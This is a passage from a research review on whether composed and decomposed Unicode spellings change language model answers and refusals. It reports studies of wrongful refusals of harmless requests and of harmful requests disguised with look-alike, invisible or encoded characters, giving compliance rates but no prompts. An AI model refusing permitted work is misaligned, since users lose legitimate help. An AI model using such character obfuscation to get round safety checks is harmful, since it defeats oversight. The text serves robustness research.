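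Some of these flips come from the judge. Qwen 2.5 gave five byte-identical replies to each of 154 prompts, but the judge labelled those replies inconsistently for nine of those prompts.

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) found a much lower rate after flips were checked by hand. Automatic scoring of three small models under different batch conditions produced 63 candidate flips. A single reviewer judged 17 of them genuine, about 0.16 per cent of the full set. In a follow-up on 55 prompts that had appeared to flip, 22 flipped with ordinary programs and none with batch-invariant ones.

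Larsen and Kadadekar used different models, prompts and scoring methods, so their rates are not directly comparable. The noise floor depends on all three, so researchers have to measure it for their own set-up.

### A fair test of two spellings

A researcher would start with the same prompts in NFC and NFD, in several languages and scripts. They would report each language separately, because the two forms differ far more in Korean than in French. Most Hindi prompts are the same in both forms, so the researcher could add a version with precomposed letters such as U+095D. For fully marked Arabic, they could add a version with the marks in their usual order.

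The next step is to confirm that both spellings reach the tokeniser by recording the string just before tokenisation and comparing the token IDs. If the model runs on a company's servers, token counts can give only partial evidence of this.

A model with an NFC normaliser provides a control. In Hugging Face's library, Qwen 3 receives the same token IDs for both spellings, so its flip rate between them should match its noise floor. A higher rate would point to a fault in the experiment, such as a difference in how cached calculations are reused. The same model in llama.cpp would not be a valid control, because llama.cpp omits the NFC step.

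The researcher should run each spelling at least twice, at the same temperature, in random order and without reusing calculations between requests. If the server is batch-invariant and the temperature is 0, replies to identical prompts should not vary, so any difference between the spellings' replies must come from the spelling. That difference may still arise only because two tokens were almost equally likely, in which case any small edit would have changed the reply. It therefore helps to include a harmless edit, such as an extra space, for comparison.

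The judge should not be told which spelling produced a reply. If the judge is a language model, it should receive the prompt and the reply in NFC, since decomposed text could affect its behaviour. A person can then check the flips, as Kadadekar did.

### Reading the results

Suppose that a researcher tests 1,000 pairs of prompts and gets these invented results:

| | Decomposed: answer | Decomposed: refusal |
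|---|---|---|
| **Composed: answer** | 800 | 30 |
| **Composed: refusal** | 10 | 160 |

The model answered 830 composed prompts and 810 decomposed ones. *McNemar's test* checks whether such a difference could be chance. It ignores the 960 pairs with the same outcome, because they do not favour either spelling. If spelling had no effect, the 40 flips should split about evenly. The test statistic is

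(30 − 10)² / (30 + 10) = 10

This is above 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5 per cent level, so the decomposed spelling appears to cause more refusals. When there are fewer than about 25 flips, researchers usually use an exact version of the test based on coin-toss probabilities.

If there had been 30 flips in each direction, the statistic would be zero and the two refusal rates would be equal, but 60 prompts, or 6 per cent, would still have changed outcome. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) found this pattern in compressed models, whose accuracy usually changed by no more than 2 per cent while 5 per cent or more of their answers switched between right and wrong. A study that reports only averages can miss such changes, so researchers should report the flips in each direction.

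The noise floor affects the two results differently. Noise should produce about as many flips in one direction as in the other, so it does not by itself cause a significant McNemar result, but it can hide a real effect. If noise added 40 flips in each direction to the first example, the statistic would fall to (70 − 50)² / 120 = 3.3, below the threshold. This reasoning assumes that both spellings run under the same conditions. In one of Kadadekar's experiments, 28 of 31 flips between batch conditions were in the unsafe direction. If a researcher sent all the composed prompts at a quiet time and all the decomposed ones at a busy time, such flips could look like an effect of spelling.

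The total flip rate between spellings has to be compared with the noise floor, which is the flip rate between identical runs. If both are 6 per cent of prompts, the test shows no effect of spelling. If the noise floor is only 1 per cent, spelling accounts for the other 5 percentage points.

The researcher should measure the noise floor for both spellings, because the model may be less stable on one of them. Suppose the model answers a prompt with probability p in composed form and q in decomposed form, and otherwise refuses. Two independent composed runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), two decomposed runs with probability 2q(1 − q), and one run of each with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). The mixed-pair rate exceeds the average of the two same-spelling rates by (p − q)². With p = 0.9 and q = 0.6, the same-spelling rates are 18 and 48 per cent, which average 33 per cent, and the mixed-pair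 rate is 42 per cent, an excess of 9 percentage points.

The excess, averaged over all prompts, is therefore zero only if spelling changes no prompt's chance of an answer. But the excess is much smaller than the change in probability. A shift of 30 percentage points adds 9 points to the flip rate, and a shift of 5 points adds only 0.25. To detect small shifts, a researcher must use many prompts or compare next-token probabilities instead.

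## Do different tokens lead to different answers?

There is a simple argument that a model can answer canonically equivalent prompts differently:

1. A tokeniser without Unicode normalisation gives equivalent strings different tokens.
2. Decomposed letters are rare in the text that language models learn from.
3. A model therefore does not fully learn that the two spellings mean the same.
4. As a result, its answers sometimes differ between them.

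The first step follows from the proof that a lossless tokeniser never gives two different strings the same tokens. The other steps are claims about training data and trained models, so they need empirical evidence. No published study appears to have tested the conclusion directly by sending a current language model the same prompts in NFC and NFD and comparing its answers. The nearest evidence comes from a 2017 Hindi parser. Most other experiments either changed the text itself, for instance by adding accents or swapping in look-alike characters, or kept the text and changed only how it was divided into tokens.

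### How often models see decomposed letters

The second step is probably true for French, Spanish and Italian, because most web text is in NFC. The Unicode Consortium notes that a lot of older data is automatically in NFC too.

This inference is weaker for Vietnamese and for Arabic with vowel marks. It is reversed for the eight Hindi letters that NFC decomposes, because NFC training text never contains their precomposed forms.

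Outsiders usually cannot tell what a particular model was trained on. Gorman and Pinter point out that even detailed documentation often omits how the developer prepared the training text.

A model that has never seen e followed by U+0301, the combining acute accent, may still have seen the accent after other letters. NFC leaves it separate wherever Unicode has no precomposed letter, as in Yorùbá ọ́ or the Cyrillic а́ that Russian dictionaries use to mark stress. A model could learn from such text what the accent does and apply this to French.

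The pre-tokeniser may affect whether a model can apply what it learned about accents in Yorùbá to decomposed French. GPT-2's pattern usually puts the combining accent in its own chunk, so the accent has the same tokens in both languages. GPT-4o's pattern keeps the accent in the same chunk as the surrounding letters, so merges can join them. The Yorùbá ọ́ might then be a single token that shares nothing with the tokens of a decomposed é.

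### Learning from decomposed text

Decomposed text does not seem especially hard to learn from, at least when a system is trained on nothing else. *A Sub-Character Architecture for Korean Language Processing* (Stratos, 2017) used Unicode's decomposition to split every Korean syllable into its jamo before a neural network parsed the sentence. The parser beat strong competitors by a large margin with far fewer parameters.

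Results for historical French were less favourable. *Standardizing linguistic data* (2020) describes software that labels each word's part of speech and finds its dictionary form. Converting the text to NFKD reduced the number of distinct characters from 235 to 164. The conversion had improved results on a small collection of texts but made them slightly worse on a larger one. The researchers concluded that decomposition probably matters less when there is more data. They shrank the network's character embeddings from 400 numbers to 300 when they introduced NFKD, so the comparison does not isolate its effect.

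The length of the encoded text may be a separate problem. In *When does text encoding matter for language modeling?*, Jang, Arnett and Blevins (2026) trained small language models from scratch on 38 combinations of language and encoding, covering Chinese, Korean, Georgian and Tamil. They trained all the models for a given language on one pass through the same text, about 6 billion characters long. In Chinese and Korean, encodings that used fewer units per character produced significantly better models. In Georgian and Tamil, the encoding made little difference, even when one was about seven or eight times as compact as another.

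Two of the Korean encodings gave each jamo a single unit, so a syllable took two or three units. In UTF-8, a syllable decomposed by NFD takes six or nine bytes. If shorter sequences help Korean models, decomposed Korean in UTF-8 may be at a disadvantage however often a model has seen it. A BPE tokeniser with many jamo merges would reduce that disadvantage.

Each system in these three studies used one form of text for both training and testing, but the argument is about a model that has learned one form well and is then given the other.

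Some evidence suggests that models do worse on unfamiliar written forms, though it comes from adding or removing accents. Gorman and Pinter cite a study by Buhnila in which BioMistral, a medical language model, defined Romanian medical terms better when they had no accents. Everyday Romanian often omits the accents. Gorman and Pinter also tested a translation system, MarianNMT, on Russian words with and without stress marks. It translated падают, a form of the verb "to fall", correctly into Hebrew, but with a stress mark on the first а the translation meant "grow". It translated another verb, опали, correctly only with a stress mark.

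Stress marks are optional in Russian, so a human reader would read both versions as the same word. But the two versions are not canonically equivalent in Unicode, and no normal form converts one into the other. There are also few examples, and Gorman and Pinter describe them as part of a preliminary survey.

### Consistent spelling in a Hindi parser

Gorman and Pinter's Hindi experiment varied canonically equivalent spellings. It used the Hindi Dependency Treebank, whose annotators had stored some letters in two ways, and UDPipe, a parser that Straka and Straková entered in a 2017 competition. UDPipe links each word to the word it depends on. In "she reads books", for example, "books" depends on "reads" as its object. The usual measure is the *labelled attachment score*, the percentage of words that get both the right link and the right label, such as "object".

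Gorman and Pinter trained and tested the parser on the unmodified treebank and got a score of 87.09. When they converted both the training and test sentences to NFKC and kept all other settings the same, the score rose to 87.38. This gain of 0.29 points means the parser made about 2.2 per cent fewer errors.

The probable cause is that the unnormalised treebank encoded some identical-looking words in different ways, so the parser treated them as different words. What it learned about "flood" in one encoding did not apply to "flood" in the other. Normalisation gave each of these words a single encoding.

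NFKC splits U+095C and U+095D, the Hindi letters in Gorman and Pinter's examples, into a base letter and a dot, or nukta. Gorman and Pinter write that it composes the nukta with its letter. According to Unicode's annex on normalisation, NFKC ends with the same composition step as NFC, which leaves both letters decomposed. The error does not affect their result, because the parser benefits from having one spelling, whichever it is. They say that any of the four normal forms will do.

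The average could hide a large effect on a few words. Gorman and Pinter do not say how many words changed. If 1 per cent of the words had two encodings and accounted for the whole gain, the parser's score on those words would have risen by 29 points. If 5 per cent did, it would have risen by about 6 points.

They also report only one score for each version of the data. Retraining a network with different random starting values can change its score slightly, so part of the gain may be due to chance. NFKC also merges compatibility characters, although these are probably uncommon in Hindi news text.

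Even if the whole gain is real, it may not carry over to language models. UDPipe trained on a few hundred thousand words and gave each word form its own embedding. A BPE tokeniser splits an unfamiliar spelling into pieces, some of which also occur in the familiar one, and a large model has far more text from which to learn how the two spellings are related. The experiment also normalised the training and test data together, so it does not show what happens when a system trained on one spelling receives the other.

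### Normalising the text that models learn from

Two later studies look at normalisation in the training of tokenisers and language models. In *Multilingual Tokenization through the Lens of Indian Languages*, normalisation changed 13,621 of the 312,500 words in a test set, or 4.36 per cent, and up to 6 per cent of the distinct words. In these words, the researchers replaced the anusvāra, a dot that stands for a nasal sound, with the matching nasal consonant, so अंदर ("inside") became अन्दर. Both are accepted spellings of the same word, but they are not canonically equivalent, and NFC and NFKC leave them different, much as they leave "colour" and "color" different. The figures therefore do not measure how often canonically equivalent spellings occur.

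BPE tokenisers trained on normalised text used about 0.05 fewer tokens per word at every vocabulary size. The average fell from 2.190 to 2.137 with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and from 1.568 to 1.517 with 256,000. These figures do not show whether a model's answers change.

Altıntaş and Raffel tested NFC in November 2026 with MoTo, a system that has a separate BPE tokeniser for each of 21 languages. They report that in early trials NFC was the best normalisation across all 21. It worked better than leaving the text unnormalised even in Arabic and Farsi, where it can change the order of vowel marks. They explain that the benefit of having fewer spellings of the same text outweighed the harm from occasional reordering.

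They give no figures for this comparison, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Their main results do not show it either, because every version of MoTo uses NFC and the tokenisers they compare it with differ in other ways too. They also trained only one model for each setting.

If the finding holds, mixed spellings make training less efficient. This supports the third step of the argument, since a model that already treated the spellings as the same would gain little from normalisation. But the finding compares a model trained with NFC to one trained without it, so it does not measure how often a single model changes its answer when a user changes the spelling.

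The effect may be larger in languages with less training text. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* compares 123 language models that use 54 tokenisers and finds that the choice of tokeniser matters in every language, and most in those with the least text. The tokenisers differ in many respects, so this is only weak evidence about normalisation.

### Fourteen models with different tokenisers

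*TokSuite* is the most careful test of how tokenisers affect a model's answers. The researchers trained 14 language models with the same architecture, data sources and number of training steps, but gave each a different published tokeniser. Each model has about a billion parameters, not counting its embeddings, and was trained on about 100 billion tokens. If two tokenisers shared a token, its embedding started with the same values in both models.

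The models then answered multiple-choice questions such as "The capital of France is". The researchers chose 40 easy questions that most of the models got right in English. Native speakers translated these into Italian, Turkish, Farsi and Chinese, and also wrote altered versions with changes that occur in real text, such as typing errors and missing accents. With extra questions on mathematics and science, the benchmark has 4,941 items.

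*TokSuite* measures the effect of a change by the relative drop in accuracy:

relative drop = (accuracy on original questions − accuracy on altered questions) / accuracy on original questions

A model that answers 80 per cent of the original questions correctly and 60 per cent of the altered ones has a drop of 0.25. The paper calls the original questions "canonical", which has nothing to do with canonical equivalence. The table gives the mean drop over all 14 models for some of the changes:

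| Change to the question | Language | Mean relative drop |
|---|---|---|
| Decorative Unicode characters, such as letters in circles | English | 0.53 |
| Pinyin (Chinese in Latin letters) with tone marks | Chinese | 0.49 |
| Optional vowel marks added | Farsi | 0.41 |
| Zero-width characters inserted | Farsi | 0.24 |
| Typed on an English keyboard | Italian | 0.18 |
| Typed on an English keyboard | Turkish | 0.16 |
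| Look-alike letters from another script | English | 0.11 |
| Wrong accents, such as é for è | Italian | 0.10 |
| Zero-width characters inserted | Chinese | −0.01 |

None of these changes produces a canonically equivalent question. The paper's overall figure for diacritics, a mean drop of 0.44, combines the Farsi questions with added vowel marks and the Chinese questions in Pinyin, so it isn't evidence about composed and decomposed accents.

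The Chinese part of that figure may have little to do with accents, because Pinyin rewrites the whole question in Latin letters. The mean drop was larger without tone marks (0.60) than with them (0.49). The marks may have helped the models, and most of the difficulty probably came from the change of script.

The Italian and Turkish keyboard tests are somewhat more relevant to the question. Someone using an English keyboard types s for ş, for example. If a model ignored combining marks, it would process decomposed Turkish much like Turkish without the marks. It would lose roughly as much accuracy as in the keyboard test, apart from any harm done by the extra tokens. A model that makes some use of the marks should lose less. This is only a rough guide, since stray marks could reduce accuracy more than missing ones do.

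### Why NFC made no visible difference

Qwen 3 and Aya, whose tokenisers apply NFC, had an average drop of 0.26 over all the changes, the same as Llama 3.2, whose tokeniser applies no normalisation. This is expected, because NFC cannot undo the changes in the benchmark. It does not remove a Farsi vowel mark, turn é into è or replace a Cyrillic о with a Latin o.

The separate results fit this explanation. With look-alike letters, the drop was 0.11 for Qwen 3, 0.12 for Llama 3.2 and 0.28 for Aya, the largest of any model. Qwen 3 had the largest drop for zero-width characters in Farsi, at 0.38. On Farsi vowel marks, Llama 3.2 dropped by 0.60 and Qwen 3 by 0.41, but NFC is unlikely to be the reason. Like Llama 3.2's tokeniser, GPT-2's tokeniser and the byte-level ByT5 do not normalise, yet both had a drop of only 0.42.

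XGLM's tokeniser applies NFKC, which converts many decorative characters to ordinary letters before the model receives them. XGLM's drop for decorative characters was 0.11, compared with 0.51 to 0.61 for the other 13 models. But the conversion also prevents XGLM from distinguishing decorative letters from ordinary ones or reproducing the decorative ones.

By the same reasoning, the drop from composed to decomposed questions would be exactly zero for Qwen 3 and Aya. It is unknown for the ten tokenisers without normalisation.

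TokenMonster, the only tokeniser that applies NFD, had the lowest average drop, 0.17. This is weak evidence for NFD, because TokenMonster also chooses tokens in an unusual way. The researchers suspect that it did well because it gives more consistent tokens to variants of a word, such as "hello" with and without a space in front. Its model was also the least accurate on the original questions, averaging 0.76 against 0.84 for all 14 models.

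Small differences between models may be due to chance. Llama 3.2 answered 30 of the 40 original Farsi questions correctly (75 per cent). If a test contains one altered version of each question, a single extra mistake raises the drop by 1/30, or about 0.03.

Larger models were only slightly more robust. *TokSuite* compares models with 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, all using Llama 3.2's tokeniser. Their average drops were 0.26, 0.26 and 0.22, although the larger models answered more of the original questions correctly. Commercial-scale models trained on far more text also showed only modest improvements.

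It is uncertain whether this applies to decomposed letters. Some of the altered questions are harder for people too, and a larger model cannot recover information that a typing error has removed, but decomposing a letter removes no information. Training on more text also exposes a model to more decomposed letters, which gives it more chances to learn what they mean.

### Unfamiliar tokens for the same bytes

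The main objection to the argument is that language models can cope with token combinations that hardly ever appeared in their training data. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on alternative segmentations of unchanged text, such as "c" and "at" instead of the single token "cat".

Models see almost none of these splits in training, but those trained to follow instructions still did well on a range of tasks in English, even when the splits were very different from the usual ones. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this ability comes from the later stages of training, when models learn to respond fluently to users. If a model can recognise "cat" from such pieces, it may also recognise é from an e and an accent.

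The result is weaker outside English. Ghosh and Jyothi repeated the test in 27 languages for *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*. They tested three models on six sets of questions covering mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge. For each prompt, they picked at random from all the splits the vocabulary allowed, and in a separate test they gave every character its own token. They changed the tokens in both the instructions and the answer options.

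| Model | Average score with the usual tokens | Relative drop, random splits | Relative drop, one token per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9 | 24% | 41% |
| Qwen3 8B | 64.7 | 11% | 16% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74.4 | 10% | 21% |

Performance generally fell further as the splits became finer. English was among the more stable languages, while Llama lost a good deal of accuracy in German, French and Portuguese. Languages that a tokeniser already splits into many pieces were more sensitive. Ghosh and Jyothi found that English questions with more tokens per word were also more likely to be answered wrongly when the split changed.

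These experiments changed the tokens but kept the bytes. Decomposing a prompt changes both. The small tokeniser from the earlier example shows the difference:

| Input | Bytes | Token IDs | When the tokeniser produces these tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composed café | 63 61 66 C3 A9 | 259 | Whenever the text has a composed café |
| Composed café, alternative segmentation | 63 61 66 C3 A9 | 258, 257 | Never |
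| Decomposed café | 63 61 66 65 CC 81 | 258, 101, 204, 129 | Whenever the text has a decomposed café |

The decomposed spelling is in one respect harder for a model than the alternative segmentation. For the alternative segmentation, the model only needs to have learned that the tokens "caf" and "é" together spell a familiar word. For the decomposed spelling, it also needs to have learned that the bytes 65 CC 81 represent the same letter as C3 A9. The two sequences have no bytes in common, so the model can learn this only from text that uses both spellings in similar contexts, or from text about Unicode.

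In another respect, a decomposed spelling may be easier for a model to handle than an alternative segmentation of the same string. A tokeniser that always splits a string the same way never produces the alternative segmentation, so the model does not see it in training. But the tokens of a decomposed spelling are the usual ones for that string. If the training text contains a decomposed café and the developer does not normalise it, the model sees those tokens, though not often.

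Random splits affect almost every word of a prompt, but decomposition in French affects only the accented words, and the rest of the sentence can help the model guess them. In the question about the capital of Népal, only one word changes, and its consonants stay the same. In Korean, decomposition changes every syllable, so there is no unaffected text to help.

For these reasons, the drops of 10 to 24 per cent are not estimates of the effect of decomposed prompts, which could be much smaller in French and larger in Korean. The experiments show that a model's understanding can depend on how the text is tokenised, even when no character has changed. They also show that the loss is usually partial, so a model that receives rare tokens may still answer most questions correctly.

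### Where a direct test could start

Evaluations of language models often remove the evidence needed to test whether different tokens lead to different answers. *Evaluating In-Context Learning and Retrieval Strategies for Devanagari Post-OCR Correction* (2026), a study of how well models correct errors in scanned text, converts every output to NFC before scoring it. It also deletes two kinds of invisible joining character that some models insert. This makes sense for counting recognition errors, but the scores can no longer show whether a model changed the code points used to write a letter.

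According to the paper, the conversion joins each consonant and its vowel sign into a single code point, but Unicode has no such code points for Hindi's script.

Embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that software can search by meaning, would also be worth testing. *mxbai-embed-large thinks “Hokkaidō” and “Éire” are the same word* (2026) describes a popular embedding model that, when run through the program Ollama, gives identical embeddings to the names of the Japanese island and Ireland. "Hokkaidō" and "Hokkaido" have a similarity score of only 0.51, where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. The page attributes this to a tokeniser defect that affects any short text with accents. It compares accented spellings with plain ones and unrelated words with each other, so it does not show how the model treats NFC and NFD.

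*TokSuite* already provides most of what is needed to test language models directly. Its 14 models and questions are public, and a researcher could convert the Italian and Turkish questions to NFD with one line of code. Qwen 3 and Aya would serve as controls. The main obstacle is that there are only 40 questions per language. One changed answer moves accuracy by 2.5 percentage points, so detecting an effect of 1 or 2 points would require more questions.

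A test might give the opposite ranking if it required coding agents (models that edit files and run programs) to open files with decomposed names. An NFC tokeniser converts these names to composed form, so the model can't see the form it has to copy.

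## Do different encodings change refusals?

No published study appears to have compared a model's refusals of the same requests in NFC and NFD. The closest experiments either repeated identical requests or made changes that break canonical equivalence, such as swapping in look-alike characters. They suggest which requests are most likely to switch between being refused and being answered, and what besides normalisation form can cause the switch.

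### The boundary hypothesis

A factual question has many possible wrong answers, but a request usually has two main outcomes: the model helps or it refuses. As a simplified picture, suppose that each request has a score s, and that the chance of a refusal is 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). At a score of 0, the boundary, the chance is 50 per cent. If decomposing a prompt lowered every score by 0.5, the chances would change as follows:

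| Request | Score when composed | Chance of refusal, composed | Chance of refusal, decomposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmful | 4 | 98.2% | 97.1% |
| Borderline | 0 | 50.0% | 37.8% |
| Clearly harmless | −4 | 1.8% | 1.1% |

The same shift changes the chance of refusal by 12 percentage points for the borderline request and by about one point for the other two. The *boundary hypothesis* is that a change of spelling causes a small shift like this, which matters only for requests the model could easily have either refused or answered. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) applies a similar idea to wrongful refusals. It assumes, for simplicity, that a flat surface inside the model separates the requests it refuses from those it answers.

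Changing the encoding of a prompt could affect refusals more than answers, because the first few words of a reply often determine whether it is a refusal. A reply that begins "I can't help" will probably continue as a refusal, whereas a correct answer can begin in several ways. But refusals could also be less sensitive to encoding, because several words usually indicate the purpose of a request. If one of them is split into unfamiliar tokens, the others are unchanged, while a question about the capital of Népal depends heavily on a single name.

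The hypothesis would be wrong if clear requests flipped about as often as borderline ones, after allowing for the noise floor, or if models refused even clearly harmless requests because their spelling was unusual. Confirming it would require a low flip rate on clear requests, and borderline requests would have to flip more often between spellings than between identical runs. Without the second result, the low flip rate could mean that spelling has no effect at all.

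### Flips between identical prompts

Repeated runs are a partial test of the hypothesis, because they can slightly change a model's probabilities without changing the prompt. Larsen counted a request as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies had the same label. For Llama 3.1 8B, 89.3 per cent of 112 copyright requests were unstable, but none of 15 self-harm requests were. Larsen suggests that models are less certain where the limits of acceptable help are unclear, as they are with copyright. This fits the hypothesis, although Larsen sorted the requests into categories afterwards, by keyword.

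In all four models, requests that received more compliant replies were also less stable. This is weaker evidence because the pattern partly follows from how stability is calculated. A request refused 20 times out of 20 has no compliant replies and perfect stability, and any compliant reply would lower its stability.

The flip rate also depends on how a flip is defined. When responses were labelled as refusal, partial help or full help, an average of 24.9 per cent of requests across all temperatures received more than one label. Counting partial help as compliance reduced the average to 17.8 per cent, and counting it as refusal reduced it to 11.4 per cent.

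Kadadekar compared refusals with answers by changing only how the server batched identical prompts. In three small models, labels changed for 0.51 per cent of safety prompts and 0.14 per cent of knowledge and reasoning questions. But most of the apparent changes turned out to be false when checked by hand, often because the automatic scorer had misread a reworded refusal. In a larger experiment with 15 models, safety labels changed 0.94 times as often as the others, so there was no sign that refusals are generally more sensitive than answers.

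Safety flip rates varied more between models than between types of prompt, ranging from zero to 2.39 per cent across models. Models whose text changed more often under batching also had more safety flips. These averages do not decisively test the boundary hypothesis, because they depend on how many borderline requests a test set contains.

Other measurements suggest that the noise floor varies between languages as well as between models. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeated English prompts at temperature 0. Between 12 and 58 per cent of replies were identical, depending on the model and condition, but only 1.0 to 4.3 per cent of refusal labels changed. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Koyejo (2026) analysed 1.9 million responses from 61 model configurations in ten languages and found more uncertain responses in languages with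 little training text.

### Seven versions of 300 harmful requests

*Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (Maddula, 2026) varied the characters themselves. It uses "non-canonical" to mean anything other than plain text, a third sense of the word that is unrelated to canonical equivalence. The study gave five small open-weight models 300 harmful requests in seven versions each, which produced 10,500 responses. A language model labelled most of the responses, and simple rules labelled the rest.

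| Version of the request | Safe response | Harmful compliance | Comprehension failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 76.87% | 22.87% | 0.27% |
| Emojis | 79.60% | 20.27% | 0.13% |
| Look-alike characters | 76.33% | 16.87% | 6.33% |
| Invisible characters | 82.13% | 17.20% | 0.67% |
| Digits for letters | 60.40% | 2.40% | 36.47% |
| Encoded text | 32.93% | 0.13% | 65.60% |
| Mixed changes | 62.40% | 2.40% | 34.47% |

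The remaining responses, at most 1.33 per cent of any version, were too unclear to label. In the last three rows, harmful compliance almost disappeared, but safe responses also became less common because the models often misunderstood the request. Counting every harmless reply as a refusal would have made this look like an improvement in safety.

The averages for look-alike and invisible characters hide changes in both directions. Each row below covers the same 1,500 combinations of model and request:

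| Version compared with plain text | Harmful both times | Harmful only in plain text | Harmful only when altered | Harmful neither time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike characters | 207 | 136 | 46 | 1,111 |
| Invisible characters | 240 | 103 | 18 | 1,139 |

With look-alike characters, harmful compliance fell by 6 percentage points, but 182 outcomes (12 per cent) changed. Of the 136 responses that stopped being harmful, 82 became safe, 51 became comprehension failures and three became unclear. With invisible characters, average harmful compliance fell by 5.67 points and 8 per cent of outcomes changed. Almost all the responses that stopped being harmful became safe.

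Some of these flips may be noise. Maddula sampled each prompt only once, with each model's default settings, so the study doesn't measure how often responses flip when the same prompt is repeated. But noise alone would be unlikely to produce so many more flips in one direction than in the other.

The unusual characters may still not be the cause, because the emoji and invisible-character versions also rephrased the request as a question. Gemma 2 9B's harmful compliance fell from 12.00 per cent in plain text to 0.33 and 0.67 per cent in those two versions, but only to 10.33 per cent in the look-alike version, which kept the original wording but added an emoji. Gemma 3 4B showed a similar pattern. For these two models, the new wording explains the results better than the invisible characters do.

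Mistral 7B produced 85 per cent of the harmful responses in the study, so it strongly influences the averages. With look-alike characters, the total number of harmful responses fell only because Mistral's fell from 273 to 176, while its comprehension failures rose from 1 to 55. The combined total for the other four models rose slightly. Neither Llama model had a statistically significant change in any version.

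None of the seven versions tests canonical equivalence. NFC would not turn any altered request back into the plain one, and most of the original requests would have been the same in NFC and NFD because they were in English.

### Harmless requests in look-alike characters

Maddula included no harmless requests, so some of the safe responses may have come from models that would have refused anything in the same characters. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics. Their altered requests followed an introduction that described the text as encoded, so they also tested the introduction with ordinary text. The table gives the refusal rates for the harmless requests:

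| Model | Plain text | Introduction, ordinary letters | Introduction, look-alike letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10% | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11% | 12% | 33% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 16% | 46% | 50% |
| Mistral 7B | 1% | 12% | 64% |

Most of Llama's increase in refusals came from the introduction. With look-alike letters, it refused 98 per cent of harmful requests and 99 per cent of harmless ones, so its refusals no longer depended on whether a request was harmful. Most of Mistral's increase came from the look-alike letters, and Qwen's refusals hardly changed until the letters were replaced with look-alikes.

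The judge also counted replies as refusals if they only repeated the request or were irrelevant to it. Two annotators re-examined a sample of replies from the study. Of the replies that the judge had counted as refusals, one annotator put 63 per cent in those two categories and the other put 49 per cent.

Even so, a small shift near a boundary can't easily explain the Mistral result. Mistral had answered 99 of the 100 harmless requests in plain text, so only a few can have been borderline. Look-alike letters seem to cause a much larger disturbance, or to make the text hard to read. Decomposition might have a weaker effect, at least in French, where it leaves most letters unchanged.

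Zhang and colleagues also tried mathematical bold letters, which are only compatibility equivalent to ordinary ones. Llama refused 41 per cent of harmless requests in these letters, Qwen 9 per cent and Tülu 6 per cent. Mistral could not read them. The effect of an unusual character set therefore depends on both the characters and the model.

Training also affects refusal rates. From the first to the last stage of Tülu 3's published safety and instruction training, refusals of harmless requests fell from 79 to 48 per cent when the requests were written in look-alike letters, and from 45 to 16 per cent when they were in plain text.

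### Wrongful refusals in other languages

Studies of other languages and scripts report many refusals of harmless prompts, but they do not separate the effect of encoding from those of vocabulary, culture and topic. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tested eight open models on harmless prompts in 60 languages. The models refused between 3.2 and 31.8 per cent of these prompts. These rates may be too high, because human raters agreed that a prompt was harmless in only 65 per cent of the cases they checked.

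*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports an average refusal rate of 9.8 per cent for harmless prompts in lower-resource languages. *TukaBench* (2026), which covers English and six African languages, reports refusal rates often near 50 per cent. The clearer difference between English and the African languages was in incoherent or off-topic replies, which could be miscounted as refusals.

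Longer token sequences do not seem to cause refusals by themselves. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) asked models to rewrite hateful text without the hate. Wrongful refusals were common in Spanish and rare in Chinese, but in both languages the refused texts had about the same range of lengths as the rest. This makes it less likely that models would refuse decomposed prompts merely because they use more tokens. However, the study compared different texts, not two encodings of the same text.

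Encoding may matter more when a refusal depends on a single word. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) examines harmless requests that a model declines because of one word. If such a word has an accent, decomposing it could change how the model responds. This possibility is a reason to test accented words in particular, but it isn't evidence that the effect exists.

*Mizan* (Alseelawi and Aljumaily, 2026), a benchmark of Iraqi Arabic, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused six of 50 comprehension questions in Iraqi Arabic and none in standard Arabic. Both use the same script, so the script cannot be the cause. The refused questions were about everyday Iraqi words, such as *khosh* ("good") and *hassa* ("now"). The other 26 systems refused no questions in either variety. Claude Fable 5 refused the same questions in three runs, so the refusals were not random.

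### When a separate filter refuses

Claude Fable 5's refusals contained no generated text, and Anthropic's system labelled them "cyber", its category for computer security. This suggests a separate filter stopped the questions before the model could reply. Anthropic's launch announcement, as quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, describes the filters as separate AI systems that can prevent the main model from responding. According to Anthropic's support pages, the filters check every request to Fable 5 and 5.1.

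Such a filter may have its own tokeniser and normaliser, and nothing requires a company to choose the same ones for the filter as for the main model. Suppose that a message reaches both in its original form, and that each system either applies NFC or leaves the text unchanged:

| Which system applies NFC? | Which system receives different tokens for the two spellings? |
|---|---|
| Both | Neither |
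| Only the main model | Only the filter |
| Only the filter | Only the main model |
| Neither | Both |

In the second row, the filter could refuse a harmless decomposed prompt even though the main model would have received the same tokens as for the composed one. In the third row, the filter would treat both spellings alike, but the model might not. Outsiders usually cannot tell which row applies to a commercial service.

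The boundary hypothesis also applies to filters, because they usually block a request when its score passes a threshold. A cautious threshold puts more harmless requests close to it. Anthropic tuned Fable 5's safeguards conservatively and acknowledged that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, although they trigger in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. Anthropic initially blocked almost all biology queries. With a rule that broad, the topic would probably decide the outcome however the text is encoded.

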